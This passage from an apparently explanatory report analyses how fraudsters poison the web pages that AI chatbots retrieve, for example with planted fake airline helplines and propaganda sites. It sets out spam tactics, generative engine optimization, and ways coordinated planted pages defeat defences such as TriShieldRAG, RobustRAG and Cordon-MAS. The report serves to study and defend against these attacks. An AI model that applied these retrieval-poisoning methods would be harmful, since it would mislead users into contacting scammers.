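Data voids also explain the Pravda citations better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 had some other basis. Gemini's rate of 13.5% works out at 14 of the 21, yet almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini may have relied on other websites, its training or the wording of the question. The researchers could not rule out that it made things up, although they found no invented web addresses, and several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions.

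The other 30 answers that cited Pravda did not use the link to support a false claim, but only one explicitly identified a Pravda website as a source of disinformation. About two-thirds warned that the claims were unverified or connected them to known disinformation campaigns. The remaining third presented the network's stories as one side of "conflicting reports". Although these answers contain no false claims, they make a propaganda site look like a respectable outlet.

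The researchers call their work preliminary. They tested models that have since been replaced, using 13 questions in English on a single day. Their audit is still the more informative of the two because it distinguishes between supporting a claim and citing the network, and between obscure and familiar questions.

### Separating the possible causes

A chatbot that gives out a false helpline number may have retrieved a planted page, found no reliable page to contradict it, or learned in training to defer to whatever it reads. All of these can be true of the same answer. Somebody with full access to the system could separate them with four checks:

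1. Ask the question with search turned off. If the false number still appears, the model has learned it.
2. Remove the planted page from the results. If the false number disappears, that page was responsible.
3. Add a reliable page that gives the correct number. If the answer improves, a lack of other sources contributed.
4. Give the same pages to a copy of the model from before its grounding training. If that copy is more cautious, the training contributed.

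The third check could be especially useful when applied to Dark Sourcery. Thousands of reliable pages mention Lufthansa and Delta, but perhaps few of them give a telephone number for changing a booking, so even a famous company can have a data void around a particular question.

Outsiders can roughly perform the first two checks, as Germain in effect did by publishing a page on a subject nobody had covered, and can attempt the third by publishing a correction. Only a developer can perform the fourth, and no developer appears to have published one for any of these cases. The incidents therefore confirm that attackers can get chatbots to retrieve and repeat their pages, but do not establish whether a grounding reward made the chatbots easier to fool.

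## What search engines learned from fighting web spam

Search engines have dealt with deceptive pages since the 1990s. Before then, research in information retrieval, the study of how to find documents that match a query, mostly used controlled collections such as news stories and scientific papers, whose authors had no reason to fool the software. Adversarial information retrieval studies ranking when page authors try to deceive the ranker. At the field's first international workshop, in May 2005, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) presented *Web Spam Taxonomy*, which classified the tricks then in use. They defined spamming as any deliberate action meant to make a page seem more relevant or important than its true value justifies, and estimated that 10% to 15% of the web's content was spam.

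Each signal that search engines adopted worked until authors found a cheap way to produce it.

### Word counts

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words they shared with the query. In the simple version that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe, each shared word adds

(share of the page's words that are this word) × (pages in the collection ÷ pages containing the word).

Suppose a 30-word page uses "helpline" six times, and 4 of the 40 pages in the collection contain the word. The page's score for "helpline" is (6/30) × (40/4) = 2. If the author adds the word another 20 times, a tactic called keyword stuffing, the score rises to (26/50) × (40/4) = 5.2, although the page is no more useful.

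Spammers also dumped whole dictionaries into their pages. This worked best for queries with rare words, because few other pages competed for those queries, much as a data void helps an attacker today. To get past filters that looked for repetition, spammers scattered their keywords through copied news articles. They hid the added text from human readers by making it white on a white background, or by cloaking, sending one version of a page to the search engine and another to visitors.

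Search engines responded by giving less weight to whatever page authors could fake most easily. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their 1998 description of the first version of Google, Brin and Page observed that efforts to use page descriptions readers couldn't see had largely failed, because people abused any such text to manipulate rankings.

### Links and link farms

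Links looked harder to fake, since an author writes the page but other people decide whether to link to it. Brin and Page's measure, PageRank, treats a page as important if important pages link to it. In a standard form, the score of a page p is

r(p) = 0.85 × (sum of r(q) ÷ links on q, over every page q that links to p) + 0.15 ÷ N,

where N is the number of pages on the web. One can picture a person who clicks random links 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. PageRank is the chance of finding that person on a given page.

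The last term is the weak point, because every page receives 0.15 ÷ N simply for existing. A spammer can create many pages and pool their scores. In a link farm, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call a spam farm, n pages all link to one target, and the target links back to all of them. Write s for the minimum score, 0.15 ÷ N, and t for the target's score. Each farm page then scores s + 0.85 × t ÷ n, so

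t = s + 0.85 × n × (s + 0.85 × t ÷ n),

which gives t = s × (1 + 0.85n) ÷ 0.2775. With 100 farm pages, the target scores about 310 times as much as a page with no links to it. With 1,000 pages, it scores about 3,070 times as much. By 2005, cheap domains and web hosting had made large farms common.

Spammers also collected links from outside their farms. They posted links in blog comments, slipped entries into carelessly edited directories and bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. Some built "honey pots", useful pages such as copies of software manuals, to attract links from legitimate sites and raise the score of the spam pages that the honey pots linked to.

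Some spam sites ranked near the top. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, examined a sample of the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. Almost 20% of the sampled sites from PageRank positions 87 to 751 were spam. Further down, in the range that an average spammer could reach, about half were spam.

### TrustRank

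Gyöngyi and colleagues changed the term in PageRank that link farms exploit. Their method, TrustRank, divides the 0.15 equally among a small set of seed pages that a person has checked, and gives none of it to other pages. Trust then spreads along links the same way PageRank does. The method relies on what they call approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

Suppose the only seed, A, links to B, which links to C. A farm page F links to a spam page S, but no outside page links to either. Since nothing links to A, its score is 0.15. B receives 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and C receives 0.85 × 0.1275, or about 0.108. S and F get 0. Adding a million farm pages would not change these scores, because the new pages would have no trust to pass on.

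Now suppose B also links to S, perhaps because a spammer posted the link in a comment on B. B's trust is split between its two links, so C and S each receive 0.85 × 0.1275 ÷ 2, or about 0.054.

| Page | B links only to C | B also links to S | S also links back to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trusted seed) | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| C | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| S (spam) | 0 | 0.054 | 0.195 |
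| F (farm page) | 0 | 0 | 0.166 |

The result is worse in the last column, where S links back to its farm page. The two pages pass trust back and forth, and S ends up with a higher score than the seed. One careless link halves the score of an honest page and puts a spam page above a site that a human expert approved. Brin and Page were too optimistic when they suggested that giving the extra score only to chosen pages could make deliberate manipulation "nearly impossible".

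Choosing the seeds took weeks of manual work. Gyöngyi and colleagues first looked for sites from which a user could reach many others by following links. Many of the top candidates were spam, because spammers had copied entire web directories. The researchers discarded sites that no major directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the rest, and kept 178 that had a clearly identifiable owner, such as a government body, university or company.

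With those 178 seeds, the top five of TrustRank's 17 groups of sites contained almost no spam. Spam sites that PageRank had placed in its second-highest group fell an average of seven groups under TrustRank. The benefit was smaller further down the ranking. Good sites made up 86% of the sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, compared with 82% of the whole test sample.

More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave each a score of 0 unless it was a seed. This mattered little for a search engine, which would rank such sites low anyway, but it matters a great deal for the traveller. If nobody has linked to Larkfield Air's new website, TrustRank cannot distinguish it from the fraudster's directory.

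### The quality of the content

Search engines also judge whether a page is useful to readers. Google's current spam policies prohibit "scaled content abuse", which is producing large numbers of unoriginal pages to manipulate rankings, whether a person or an AI system writes them. They also prohibit copying other sites without adding anything useful and publishing product pages that only repeat the seller's description.

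Quality is hard to judge from one page, so Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. Spammers exploited this by putting their pages on domains with good reputations. Google's examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's domain and payday-loan reviews on an educational site. Google staff may review a suspicious section of a site, checking, for example, who wrote it, whether its design matches the rest and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Google may then penalise the section in search results, except in the European Economic Area, where it may instead rank the section separately, without the benefit of the main site's reputation.

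### Scoring sites by their facts

None of these signals measures whether a page is true. A gossip site can attract many links, and a well-written page can contain a false number. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), from Google, proposed scoring a source by the share of its factual claims that are correct. Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion simple statements from the web, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". A statistical model then separated the programs' reading errors, which were far more common, from errors on the pages.

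The definition is circular, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge: a source is accurate if its facts are correct, and a fact is probably correct if accurate sources state it. Their method starts from a guess and alternates between the two. By default, it assumes that every source is right 80% of the time and that each question has ten possible wrong answers. A source with accuracy A therefore gives the true answer with probability A and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − A) ÷ 10. Each source multiplies the odds in favour of its own answer by

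A ÷ [(1 − A) ÷ 10],

which is 40 when A is 0.8.

Suppose that Larkfield's contact page gives 555-0142 and three planted directories give 555-0199. The false number has three factors of 40 and the true number has one, so the method first treats the false number as 1,600 times more probable. It then re-estimates each source's accuracy as the average probability of the facts it states. If these pages state nothing else, the directories' estimated accuracy rises to nearly 100% and the contact page's falls to nearly zero, and further rounds do not correct the error.

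Dong and colleagues address this circularity partly through redundancy, since honest sources usually outnumber dishonest ones on facts that many pages mention. They also start with better guesses about each source's accuracy by checking it against Freebase, a public database of facts. Even then, the method may not pick the airline's true phone number. If the airline's page started at 99% accuracy and each directory at 50%, the factors would be 990 for the true number and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 for the false one, which is roughly a tie. A fraudster could also raise a directory's starting score by copying 99 correct phone numbers and adding one false one.

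The calculation assumes that sources are independent, so it counts three copies of a claim as three separate pieces of evidence. Dong and colleagues write that detecting copying among billions of web sources remained an open problem. SearchGEO's citation chains and EchoSpec's reworded copies exploit the same weakness in models.

On the ordinary web, the method added information that PageRank lacked. Its scores for 119 million pages were almost unrelated to PageRank. When the researchers inspected 100 sites with high scores, they judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 15 popular gossip sites they checked fell in the bottom half for factual accuracy, although 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank. These tests are little evidence of resistance to attack, because the pages were written before the score existed and so could not have been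 designed to fool it.

### What changes when a model reads the results

A chatbot that uses a search engine still benefits from the engine's spam filters. Old spam tricks are also still useful for getting a text retrieved, since the part of PoisonedRAG's planted texts that matches the question is a modern version of keyword stuffing.

The protection is weaker once the model starts reading pages. Web spam usually leaves traces because it needs volume, such as thousands of similar pages or a dense network of links. Source poisoning may need only one page on a neglected subject or a short addition to a popular page, neither of which looks like a link farm.

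Link-based trust also applies to a page or a whole site, while a model repeats individual claims. When Gyöngyi and colleagues assessed their sample, they left out 22 sites that hosted personal pages, because each had too many writers to be called good or bad as a whole. A search agent does use such sites, as the Reddit and YouTube pages in the WARP experiments showed.

Finally, a list of results leaves readers to compare the sources themselves. Someone who searches for Larkfield's helpline can see that one number comes from the airline's own address and another from an unfamiliar directory. A model merges the pages into one answer, so a number from the fifth result can appear in the first sentence. Search engines could tolerate some bad pages low on the list because few people clicked on them, but a model may read all of the results.

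### Generative engine optimization

Search engine optimization, the business of raising pages in search results, now has a successor aimed at AI answers. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named it generative engine optimization in *GEO*. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions using the top five Google results, rewrote one page in nine ways, and measured how prominent it became in the answers. Their main score is the share of the answer's words that cite the page, with earlier sentences counting for more. The table shows seven of the results.

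| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% |
| Use an authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Stuff with keywords | 17.7% |

Quotations raised a page's share by 41%, while keyword stuffing lowered it. The model seems to have favoured pages that looked well supported, which is an easy look to produce. In one example, the rewriting software added a claim of a "staggering" 70% increase in the use of robots. The example gives no source for the figure, yet the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. A fraudster can therefore invent statistics and get the same benefit as an honest business that adds real ones.

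When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once, the lower-ranked pages gained the most. Adding citations raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115% and reduced that of the first by 30%. The researchers welcome this as a way for small publishers to compete with large ones. It also weakens the search engine's ranking as a defence, since a page that gains visibility this way may be a fraudulent one that the search engine was right to rank low.

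Later evidence suggests that rewriting is less effective. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on more than 1,900 questions in six areas, from news to video games, and measured whether the model cited a rewritten page earlier. Most methods had little effect. Moving a page up the list the model received helped much more, and the gains from rewriting shrank as more publishers adopted it. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement, because a page can supply more of an answer's words without the model citing it earlier.

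Most studies in this field also fix the set of pages in advance, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. They show what happens after a page reaches the model, but not whether rewriting the page would get it there. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search optimization remains essential, which helps defenders because it means spam filters still matter.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes software that works out what content an AI search engine favours and rewrites pages to match. It did better than adversarial methods while keeping the answers useful. *E-GEO* (2025), a study of online shopping, found a single rewriting strategy that worked across five AI search engines. When the researchers added an instruction to flag questionable content, obvious manipulation worked against a page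 and the optimised text moved towards ordinary prose. Such an instruction would remove much of the hype from product pages, but it would do little about a fraudulent phone number such as 555-0199, which a fraudster can state in ordinary prose.

### Google's rules on influencing AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google updated its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land's *google spam policies now officially cover ai overviews and ai mode* (2026) explains that the change clarifies existing rules without creating new ones. The update followed the BBC's hot-dog experiment, which Ticong (2026) cites as its background in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*.

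The policies allow ordinary optimization. A company breaks no specific rule by adding accurate statistics to its own page, but it does by hiding text, buying links or generating hundreds of empty pages. Some cases in between depend on intent. A page that ranks its own author first might be an honest opinion, a joke or an attempt to manipulate AI Overviews, and the text alone may not show which.

The Larkfield fraud is a much clearer violation. Google already forbids the pages behind Dark Sourcery. Its examples of scams include sites that pretend to offer a business's official customer support or give fake contact details for it. Its examples of user-generated spam include forum posts and files uploaded to hosting services, two of the places where scammers plant false helplines.

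Enforcement is the harder part. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, and it can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. These penalties can hurt a business that depends on its website, but a fraudster can abandon a domain and register another. Removing a university's whole website because of one uploaded file would do more harm than good, so Google has to find the individual page. The policies apply only to Google Search, so other companies' assistants need their own filters unless they use Google's results.

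## Weighing pages by where they come from

Spam filters will miss some planted pages, so developers also need defences that act after a search, when the system must decide how much each page should count. Many of these defences use provenance, meaning who published a page, who could edit it and what it copies. None of them can supply a page that the search failed to return, and missing pages were the main problem in the EchoSpec experiments.

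### A weight for each type of source

The simplest defence multiplies a page's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × source weight.

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) set the weights by hand. Peer-reviewed research gets 0.95, government pages 0.90, reports by organisations 0.70, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The table applies their weights to Larkfield Air, with made-up similarity scores.

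| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted directory, unknown source | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.315 |
| Larkfield's contact page, unknown source | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.280 |
| Larkfield's contact page, recognised as an organisation's | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.560 |
| Planted text on a government website | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.810 |

The ranking depends on how the software labels each page's source. If it recognises the airline's page, that page easily outranks the directory. If it recognises neither, the directory ranks higher because it scores better on similarity. If a fraudster gets the false number onto a government website, as the Dark Sourcery scammers did, that page outranks both.

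Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on 120 health documents that already had source labels. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But they defined relevance by topic, so this improvement is little evidence that the method favors true documents. Ten of the documents made false medical claims and carried low-weight labels. Across ten questions, these false documents filled 16 of the 50 top-five places before reweighting and 14 after. Their number fell for four questions and rose for two, apparently because the reweighting also displaced harmless documents from other low-weight sources. Ten questions are too few to establish a difference this small. False documents with forged labels were even harder to suppress.

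### Adding agreement to the score

A developer could also check whether a page agrees with the others. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, combine three layers of defence. The first screens each document for signs of PoisonedRAG's planted texts, such as a copy of the user's question. The second gives each remaining document a trust score, and the third has three models from different companies vote on the answer. The trust score is

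trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance,

and the system drops any document that scores below 0.35. Provenance is 1.0 for sources on an approved list, 0.5 for unknown sources and 0.1 for documents already tagged as poisoned. Consistency measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents. Relevance is the retriever's own score.

Suppose several planted directories repeat one another, so that each has a consistency of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.95. Even with a tag marking it as poisoned, each scores

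0.45 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.515,

and the system keeps it. Larkfield's contact page, from an unknown source and in different words, might have a consistency of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.8. It would score 0.455 and rank below a page that the system knows to be poisoned. If the tagged directory's consistency were also 0.2, it would score 0.305 and the system would drop it, so the manufactured agreement is what saves it. An untagged directory doesn't even need agreement, because provenance and relevance alone give it 0.415.

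Mohanty and colleagues had expected the consistency term to favour honest documents until planted ones became a majority, but they found that planted documents gained the advantage at 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, a collection of short web passages. On the first two collections, planted texts written to support one claim shared more words with each other than honest texts by different authors did. One planted page among five is 20% of the set, close to the two lower thresholds.

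The full system cut the attack success rate of the original PoisonedRAG texts from 79% to 1% on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues then left the user's question out of the planted texts and gave them plausible titles. All 500 documents passed the first layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defences and 56% without them. The planted documents still carried the poisoned tag. Mohanty and colleagues call this concession unrealistic, since a system that could tag the documents would hardly need the defence. Voting among the three models did not help either. When planted text filled the context, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time and the models' agreement reached 0.96 out of 1, because all three had read the same pages.

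### Answering from each page separately

RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this shared failure. It has the model answer from each page, or small group of pages, separately and then combines the answers. A planted page can therefore corrupt only one answer. Mohanty and colleagues consider this method better founded than their own vote.

In a simple version, the system retrieves five pages and takes a majority vote. Suppose all five would list 555-0142 if nobody interfered, but the fraudster replaces some of them.

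| Pages replaced | Votes for 555-0142 | Votes for 555-0199 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each replacement can take one vote from the true answer and add one to the false answer. If the true answer starts with a lead of L votes, it is certain to win against k planted pages only when

2k < L.

Here L is 5, so the answer is safe against two planted pages, whatever they contain. This guarantee is stronger than a low ASR in a test because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

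The promise depends on two assumptions. First, the attacker controls only a limited number of the retrieved pages. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) points out that RobustRAG fails once more than half are poisoned. Second, enough honest pages give the right answer on their own. If only Larkfield's contact page lists the number and the other four pages don't, L is 1 and a single planted page can produce a tie. Majority voting backfired in the fact-checking experiments for the same reason. Voting on separate answers also cannot settle a question that requires combining two pages.

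### Counting one origin once

Majority voting also counts every page as independent evidence. If three directories copied the number from one forum post, they should share one vote. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a workable rule based on where each page's support for a claim ultimately comes from. Reposts and paraphrases share an origin, while separate interviews or measurements have different ones. A page that only summarises what "multiple outlets report" adds no origin of its own. Similarly, the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link different reports of the same study, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes.

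In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models do this unprompted. They wrote 100 sets of five pages about invented subjects. In one set, every page dates the founding of a town called Veramoor to 1204, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented such claims as established 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 62% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so at most 5% of the time. These five also accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims backed by independent records, so they weren't rejecting everything.

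Another test by Jiao and colleagues is closer to the Larkfield case, since a fraudster would not admit to guessing. They wrote all the pages in the same neutral style, so only the citations revealed the shared origin. GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus still responded very differently to claims with one origin and claims with two. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, which had done well before, now accepted most of the single-origin claims.

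GPT-4o could usually recognise a shared origin when asked directly, judging 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. But when the model writing the answer received only GPT-4o's written summary, it still called 76 of the claims established. Attaching GPT-4o's judgement as an explicit label reduced that number to 3.

Jiao and colleagues therefore propose a separate provenance check, with its verdict attached to the evidence. When given a correct verdict, four OpenAI models accepted all 384 well-supported claims and none of the 400 weakly supported ones. Reaching a correct verdict is still difficult, because the fraudster's directories need not cite one another or anything else.

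Without citations, software has to infer copying from the text. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) broke 200,000 news articles into overlapping five-word phrases. They counted two articles from different outlets as near-copies if their shared phrases made up at least about 60% of the distinct phrases in either article. Nearly 19% of the articles had a near-copy, so repetition is common even where nobody intends to deceive.

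Duplicate reports strongly influenced some models. Phi4, a small open model, accepted 21% of lies about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. A note explaining that the three were reprints of one story lowered Phi4's acceptance rate only to 82%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to zero.

Metales and colleagues then removed the copies instead of warning about them, showing the model one report from each group. They tested this on about 15,000 real articles with inserted claims.

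| Lies phi4 accepted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Without merging | 57–67% |
| Copies merged | 9% |
| Reworded copies merged | 14% |
| Reworded copies with invented details merged | 34% |

Merging lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by only 2.4 percentage points, but lowered it by 10 for Llama 3.2, another small model. Phrase matching caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that language models had reworded. To catch those, Metales and colleagues checked whether a later article named any people, places or organisations missing from an earlier one. This check recognised most of the machine-reworded copies, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source. A fraudster can also write three directories that agree without copying one another, and Metales and colleagues have no solution for that.

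Counting distinct websites is no substitute for weighing pages by where they come from, because a fraudster can register three domains. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses contradictions and the number of distinct domains to decide whether to rely on retrieved claims or on the model's memory, but the model has no memory of Larkfield's number.

Merging also doesn't help a model that believes a single page. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the lies after one report. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents treated a false claim as verified in 47 of 60 cases when three publishers reported it, and in 45 of 60 when all three reports came from one publisher. Those agents needed a stricter standard of evidence more than a more accurate count of sources.

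### When merging discards real evidence

Reports from one source can still be partly independent, as when three reporters at one news agency each ring the airline. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) worked out how much such reports should count when each is right 65% of the time. The last column below follows from their figures, assuming both answers are equally likely beforehand and there is no other source.

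| Correlation between the reports' errors | Independent reports that three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Counting the source once gives 65% in every row, which is correct only for exact copies. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct probabilities. A developer who merges pages should therefore keep any new evidence from the later pages, as the Cochrane Handbook advises for medical reports.

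Software that merges similar pages can make a related mistake. *RAG Collapse* cautions that search results sometimes lack diversity because sources really do agree. For example, fifty travel sites may list the same number for Lufthansa because it is correct.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) found that AI-generated pages made up 42.7% of the references in its June 2026 sample, so a filter that removed all such pages would also discard much of the evidence.

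### Keeping page text away from the model that answers

Another approach limits what a page's text can influence. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, divide the work among four agents so that the one writing the answer never reads a retrieved page:

- The Extractor reads the pages and reduces each claim to a short record, such as "Larkfield Air; helpline; 555-0199".
- The Auditor compares the records and rejects risky ones.
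- The Gate decides whether the remaining records are sufficient, insufficient or in conflict.
- The Synthesizer writes an answer from the approved records alone.

This removes persuasive language and makes it harder for hidden instructions to reach the Synthesizer, but a false number fits into a record as easily as a true one. Catching it is the Auditor's job. For each claim, the Auditor calculates

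risk = influence × (1 − support),

where influence is how much the answer changes without the claim, and support is the share of comparable claims from other documents that agree with it. It rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. With illustrative values for influence, the Larkfield claims would fare as follows.

| Claim | Influence | Support | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555-0199, from one directory and no other page | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
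| 555-0142, from the contact page and no other page | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| 555-0199, from one of three directories, with the contact page disagreeing | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | Approved |

The formula does not distinguish a true page from a false one when no other page supports it, and it accepts a false claim that other pages support. In the last case, the Gate could still detect the conflict with the contact page and withhold an answer.

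Across five question sets, the ASR averaged 27.5% without a defence, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. On two of the sets, Yu and colleagues also tried just telling the model to look for contradictions, which lowered the ASR only from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes noticed a contradiction and still endorsed the planted claim. GPT-4o's judgements about origins similarly failed to carry over into its summaries.

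When there was no attack, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions, but its refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system.

Coordinated pages remain the system's main weakness. When several planted documents supported one another, their claims passed the Auditor 70.3% of the time and got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. The attack success rate also varied between samples of questions, from 2.0% to 26.5% on one set of scientific claims. Yu and colleagues conclude that comparing retrieved documents cannot expose collusion once the attacker controls enough of them, and that the system then needs outside evidence about who published each one.

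### Borrowed reputations

That outside evidence can also be forged. In SearchGEO, pages posing as an institution's misled several models. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that models' preferences for particular sources can outweigh the content itself, even when a prompt instructs the model to ignore those preferences. A system should therefore identify a page's publisher by its web address or a digital signature, not by the page's own claims.

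A real web address doesn't make a page reliable if anyone can write on the site, as the WARP attacks on Reddit threads showed. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner describes adding a paragraph about an invented championship to Wikipedia's article on the card game 6 Nimmt!. The paragraph cited a press release on a website that Stoner had set up. Setting up the website and making the edit took about twenty minutes. If all of Wikipedia had one weight, Stoner's paragraph would get it too, and counting the websites that agreed would give two, although Stoner had written the claim on both. It would be better to record who wrote the paragraph, how long it had stayed up and where its citation led.

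An agent can also erase a page's origin by accident. Suppose it reads the planted directory and saves a note that Larkfield's helpline is 555-0199. A week later, the note may look like the agent's own knowledge. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes how attackers can exploit such summaries or pass false text through a tool that the agent trusts. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes attaching a trust level to text when it first enters the system and giving every summary the lowest level among its sources. Only independent trusted parties can then raise that level, so repetition by untrusted pages has no effect. The scheme would still fail if an attacker fully controlled a trusted tool.

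### The cost to new and minority sources

Strict rules about origin also suppress true information from low-trust sources. In simulations with conflicting evidence, *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) limited how much a low-trust source could change an agent's beliefs. This blocked a planted claim. But when the low-trust source was correct, the same limit cut accuracy from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where the other evidence was noisiest.

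Approved lists have a similar problem with anything new. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that the most effective layer in its defence admitted only registered documents. Such a filter cannot tell a planted document from a genuine new amendment, and amendments are what users of building regulations most need. Larkfield would have the same problem if it changed its number, because its new contact page might be the only correct one on the web. TrustRank likewise gave no trust to honest pages that nobody had linked to.

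Signed documents can help a known publisher in this position. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes that government systems refuse documents without a verified signature. If Larkfield signed its contact page and the system could already verify the airline's signature, the new number would count at once. But signatures cannot stop a dishonest insider, and most small websites have no signature that a chatbot would recognise.

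### Curated collections and the open web

A developer can avoid much of this weighing by searching only documents that people have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with open web search for an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks, Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once by searching the web. Five experts then reviewed a large share of the answers and their cited sources.

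The experts objected to at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%), usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the approved articles much less often, and only for being out of date. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they lacked answers to many questions about 2026, and the model's responses generally made this clear. Web search answered far more questions, but readers could not tell from an answer's fluency or relevance whether its sources were sound.

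When Einarsson and colleagues instructed the model to prefer a list of trusted domains, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. Across all 287 web answers, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Enforcing the list in software would work better, but they are wary of a public body deciding which sources the system may use to answer citizens' questions. They suggest letting users restrict the domains instead, or showing them more about where an answer came from.

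For the traveller, a curated directory of airline contacts would be safer than the web as long as somebody kept it current. If the directory didn't list Larkfield, the chatbot could say so, or search the web and warn that the number it found was unconfirmed.

### Defences that introduce new errors

Most of these tests report how many attacks a defence stopped, which can hide answers that it made worse. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without planted passages, and with and without a defence. The net benefit of a defence is then

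successful attacks prevented − successful attacks introduced.

One defence that Dahal and Xiong adapted, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages and has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. In a test with one planted passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions, it removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and added it to 20 others. These counts include every response that mentioned the attacker's answer. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 responses, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the new errors. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. The defence therefore prevented more errors than it caused, but a count of stopped attacks alone would miss the six it caused.

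The scoring rule even changed which defence looked best. The table gives results for 100 Natural Questions items with one planted passage each.

| Defence | Responses containing the false answer | Responses endorsing it, according to a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Adapted RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| Adapted TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| Prompt warning about unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |

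RobustRAG performs best by the simple count and TrustRAG by endorsement, which is the better measure of harm to a traveller. The warning made results worse on both measures. Rankings also differ between studies. In the Cordon-MAS tests, TrustRAG barely reduced the attack success rate, from 27.5% to 26.0%, though those tests used a different attack and a different model.

The number of planted passages mattered just as much. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retriever's scores. On HotpotQA, two of them caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. The five planted passages filled all five places, so the detectors probably had no ordinary passages to compare them with.

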